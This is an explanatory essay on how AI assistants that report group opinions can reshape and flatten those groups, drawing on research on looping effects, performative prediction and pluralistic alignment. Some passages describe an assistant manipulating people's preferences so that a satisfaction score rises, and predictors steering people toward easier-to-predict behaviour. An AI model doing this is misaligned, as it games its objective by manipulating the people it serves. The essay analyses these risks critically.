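Suppose a developer has fitted a reward model to each group of raters, a common method according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The assistant tells rural residents what rural residents tend to think about a data centre. Some take this as a guide to what people like them believe and adjust their own views. Their answers to the developer's next survey partly reflect what the assistant told them, but look like fresh evidence about the group. The process repeats once the developer retrains the assistant on these answers.

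### People who change to fit a description

Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then revise the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls this a looping effect in *Kinds of People*.

Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms, at first with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, and therapists worked to bring out more of them. In 1986, Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with multiple personalities like the bars for gay people, but in 1991 he went to one.

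Hacking doesn't think a name can do this by itself. In his account, the loop also needs experts, institutions such as clinics and television talk shows, and supposed facts that people pass on. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to turn "rural residents" into a political group just by using the phrase. It would have a better chance if councils, journalists and campaigners used it too.

People can also take over their own classification. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books), Hacking gives the example of homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical condition from the late nineteenth century. Gay pride and the movements before it gave gay people back some control over how others classified them. *Technohybridism* (2026), which compares Hacking's loops with later work on algorithms, points out that AI can also propose new wordings. An assistant could therefore sort people under existing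 names and also supply a new name that a group adopts.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

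Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's error on one piece of data, z. A model θ\* is performatively stable if

θ\* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ\*)

In words, no other model would better fit the data that θ\* helped to produce. Retraining returns the same model, so the developer sees no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model.

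One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, also applies to a town. Suppose 70% of residents would support a cap on electricity bills if nobody published a prediction. When an assistant publishes one, support rises from 70% by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. If it predicts 70%, support rises to 74%. If it is retrained and predicts 74%, support reaches 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 75%, where it matches actual support.

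The developer could get an even lower error by exaggerating. If the assistant always predicted 83%, support would be about 77%. The prediction would be wrong by more than six points, but its average squared error on individual residents would fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because people are easier to predict when more of them agree. So a stable model doesn't always have the smallest possible error, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that its error can be far from the smallest. More importantly for the residents, both standards measure only the developer's error, not whether a cap would be good for the town.

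In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of this research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that a company can predict well either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. A company can test for stability quite easily by collecting new data and retraining. Finding out whether another model would have been better is much harder, because the data do not show how people would have responded to it.

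### A group that becomes easier to predict

Suppose rural residents rate a proposed cap on bills from 0 to 100. Their average is 60 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 20 points. In each round, the assistant reports the group's average, and every member moves 10% of the way towards it. After t rounds, the spread is

20 × 0.9ᵗ

| Round | Group average | Spread | Members within 10 points of the reported view |
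|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20.0 | 38% |
| 1 | 60 | 18.0 | 42% |
| 5 | 60 | 11.8 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | 7.0 | 85% |

The last column assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. The developer's tests would show a large improvement, and the developer might well attribute it to better training, even though the assistant has reported the same number every time and only the residents have changed.

The loss is easier to see when the group has a hidden division. Suppose half the members, whose bills have gone up, rate the cap at 80, while the other half rate it at 40. The average is again 60 and the spread 20. After ten rounds, the two halves rate it at 67 and 53. A clustering algorithm would have found two obvious clusters at the start, but it could now easily miss them in real, noisier data. If the assistant had instead reported each half's own average to its members, nobody's rating would have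 changed. The later data would therefore have seemed to confirm the developer's choice, whether the developer had treated the members as one group or two.

The 10% figure is invented and probably too high for most subjects, since Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed people's views. If members moved 1% of the way in each round, the spread would still be 18 after ten rounds and would take 69 rounds to halve. People also keep returning towards their original views because they have their own reasons for holding them. If each member moved 10% of the way in each round but also 5% of the way back, the spread would never fall below 6.7.

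Some convergence is also good, as in Carol Hanisch's women's group. But its members heard one another's reasons, while these residents have received only an average.

### Signs of the loop

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loop in simulations and in records of real use. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority those people repeatedly consulted. The authority summarised what the 100 had said. The simulated people started in two camps on whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, and after 200 rounds their opinions had almost entirely converged. This is weak evidence about real people, because simulated people tend to agree too easily.

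In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the variety of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. They also found increases in some cases, perhaps because people were discovering new uses. New versions may also attract different users, so the drops don't prove that anyone's views changed.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that such a loop can trap a group in a false belief if the AI and its users trust each other enough. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although it learned its beliefs from them, so they count their own opinions twice. With one AI and 100 users who do not talk to one another, the group becomes stuck if the AI and the users each discount the other's beliefs by less than a factor of ten. The result applies more directly to questions with a correct answer, such as how much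 water a data centre uses, than to whether residents should want a ban.

A personal assistant could cause nearly the opposite problem by holding each user to her own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which every assistant keeps a record of its user's values, updates it gradually and pulls her towards it. Let α be the strength of the pull and λ the speed of the updates. If conditions change at a steady rate and social influence is left aside, their equations imply that the user's values trail behind events by

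1 + α/λ

times as far as they would without the assistant. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, she is three times as far behind. If λ is 0.5, she is only 1.2 times as far behind. She may not notice, because people in the model use an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of touch. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They recommend assistants that adapt more quickly, which makes sense for this problem. But faster adaptation wouldn't help the rural residents, because the average the assistant reports to them is already up to date.

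### Limiting how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target. People have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. All of these can change, and people form them partly through interaction, including with AI. Kanwal and Tran think that an assistant can't avoid influencing what its users want, so they suggest five limits on how it does so:

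- It should not set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term commitments.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should change her preferences only by a limited amount.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit is the most relevant to the loop. It compares a person's expected preferences at time t under the assistant's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

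Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ under π] and E[θₜ under π₀]

Here θ stands for the person's preferences. The developer sets one cap on Δ at any moment and another on its total over time.

A rural resident who starts at 40, and would have stayed there without the assistant, is at 42 after one round and 45.4 after three, so a cap of 5 points would stop the assistant in the third round. The same cap on the group's average would never take effect, because the average does not move. The cap therefore has to apply to each person separately, which requires estimating what each would have thought without AI.

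Two of the other limits would not detect the problem. The assistant reports a true average, so nobody's factual beliefs become less accurate. After ten rounds the resident, now at 53, may be content with the change, and that would count as endorsement because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences she ends up with. They also leave open how to handle many users who influence one another, which is the usual situation in a group.

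### Taking turns

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose that a system could satisfy different people at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, a score is calculated by multiplying together the number of times each friend has had the kind of food they prefer. With two friends, an even split would score 5 × 5 = 25, while a nine-to-one split would score 9 × 1 = 9.

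This works for decisions that a group makes often. An assistant that writes a campaign's newsletter could open one issue with wells and the next with electricity bills. The same approach can't settle whether to build the data centre, because the town can't alternate between having one and not having one.

The assistant can also raise the score by changing the friends' tastes. If it persuades one friend to like the other's favourite food, all ten dinners suit them both and the score rises to 100. Klassen and colleagues note that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system a reason to manipulate people. Judging the dinners by the friends' original tastes would remove that reason, but it would penalise the assistant if one of them came to like Thai food on her own.

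*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a similar problem with the tests used to evaluate models. A scoring guide that fairly reflects one population of evaluators may not fairly reflect another, so a developer may have to revise the test along with the model.

### A say over the categories

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, focuses more on who decides the categories. A system has outcome pluralism if it gives varied answers or matches the views of a population, which covers all three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined. A system can easily have outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism, in which the people it affects have authority over the categories, the evidence, how their judgements are combined and any later revisions.

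Mushkani uses the term ontological flattening for turning a contested idea into a fixed technical category that people cannot easily challenge. This differs from a loss of differences between people, though it can lead to one. He sets four conditions:

1. The idea depends on its context or history, or people disagree about it.
2. The system fixes it as a category, a measure or a target.
3. The system discards disagreement and uncertainty, or treats them as noise.
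4. The people affected have no real way to contest the result.

The view the assistant attributes to rural residents meets the first three conditions, and meets the fourth unless the residents can object. Ordinary simplification does not count as flattening if the developer documents it, records dissent and allows appeals.

One of Mushkani's cases is an image generator for designing inclusive public spaces, from a project he had worked on. The process lasted two years and involved 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to decide which image in each pair the model should learn to prefer.

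Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original more often than the reverse, but many of their judgements were neutral. A neutral answer can mean that each image is better for different people, or that a picture doesn't show what matters. For example, a bench may look comfortable in both images, but neither shows whether a teenager could sit there without someone calling the police. Training on "better" and "worse" judgements loses this information.

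The participants had a real say in the criteria, which is more than most projects offer. Mushkani found less evidence that they kept authority over how others would use or revise the results. He also admits that his evidence is limited, because the cases come from his own earlier projects and nobody has tested whether the audit he proposes leads to better systems.

### Keeping the groups open to change

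Developers could start with repeated elicitation, asking people what they want at regular intervals instead of once. They would also need to ask people who do not use the assistant, for comparison. In the example, the users' spread would have fallen to 7 points while the non-users' spread remained at 20. If both had fallen, ordinary conversation or the news might be responsible. The comparison becomes less reliable over time because users talk to non-users.

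Recording dissent would also help. The assistant could tell rural residents that they disagree widely about the cap, and explain why, instead of giving them an average of their views. The developer should also keep the original answers, because after ten rounds they may be the best evidence that the group once contained two camps.

People could also define their own groups. In a short theoretical paper, *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) argue that treating communities as stable units of preference hardens the boundaries between them. They would pay more attention to how AI systems affect people and to the position those people are in. If the list of groups were open, residents whose bills have risen could add themselves without waiting for a developer to think of them.

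A category appeal would let a resident argue that "rural residents" combines two distinct groups. Mushkani wants a named person to be responsible for answering such objections and developers to decide in advance what will trigger a review. One possible trigger is the spread within a group falling by half. In the example, this would happen in the seventh round, when the two halves of the group were still almost 20 points apart. The developer could then check whether separate groups would have predicted the original answers better, and they clearly would have.

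### Gaming, fatigue and control

If anyone can add a group to the list, people have a reason to invent groups. Under a rule like MaxMin-RLHF, which improves the model for whichever group it serves worst, they could gain influence by registering a new group and reporting that it was unhappy. A data-centre company could set up "Residents for Growth" with a few dozen paid members, or with AI agents. Asking for proof of residence, such as an electricity bill, would stop some of this but would also exclude tenants whose landlords pay the bill.

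A reasonable compromise is to let anyone propose a category, but check that the group exists before it affects training. Developers should still audit the model using a fixed list of demographic groups.

Appeals also take up the time of the people they are meant to help. Residents with dry wells would have to find out how the assistant describes them, find one another and file an objection, while residents it already describes well would have to do nothing. Mushkani acknowledges this burden and calls for payment, translated materials and a limited scope. It would be fairer still if developers looked for hidden divisions themselves and then asked the people concerned.

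Some proposed categories should also be rejected. Mushkani's example is an idea of public safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk. He wants whoever rejects a category to give public reasons and allow an appeal.

A more serious worry about Constructive Alignment is that the predictions it requires would also help a company steer its users. To limit its influence, the company must predict how each way of talking to a user will change what she wants later. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the caps, the measure of distance or the baseline, so without outside rules the company would choose all three. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. If an outside body measured this power, users would at least not have to rely only on the company's own account of it.

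### What to compare the influence with

The simplest baseline is what a person would have wanted without AI. Kanwal and Tran accept that this is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. This baseline would also count against some of the best examples of people discovering a shared interest. An assistant that changed Wendy Sanford's view of her depression as much as her consciousness-raising meeting did would have exceeded almost any cap on influence. Kanwal and Tran also describe a stricter test by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which allows an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. They expect this test to rule out action in many real cases.

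A developer could instead judge an assistant by whether the person using it approves, but her answer may depend on when the developer asks. If the developer asks afterwards, an assistant that has thoroughly changed her preferences will win her approval. If only her earlier preferences count, the developer has to ignore anything she has since learned about why they were mistaken. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, would give weight to a person's past, present and future values together, though somebody would still have to choose the weights.

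The comparison needed to measure flattening is probably a better baseline for group interests too. It is what similar people come to want after discussing the same facts for the same amount of time without AI. Kanwal and Tran allow for this baseline when they suggest comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor. Researchers could randomly assign some groups to use an assistant and others to talk without one. If the spread of opinion fell from 20 to 7 in both sets of groups, the assistant would not be having an unusual effect. The weakness is that the baseline would include the pressure neighbours put on one another, as in a town where most people hope for construction jobs.

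Telling influence from manipulation requires looking at the method as well as the size of the change, because honest information can change someone's mind more than a lie does. Reasonable tests include whether the assistant's claims were accurate, whether users knew where the claims came from and could ignore them, and whether the company stood to gain from the direction of the change. The assistant in the example could pass all of these tests. It told rural residents the truth about their average opinion, and the differences between their opinions still shrank by about two-thirds. A developer that had ruled out manipulation would therefore still have to measure the spread of opinions.
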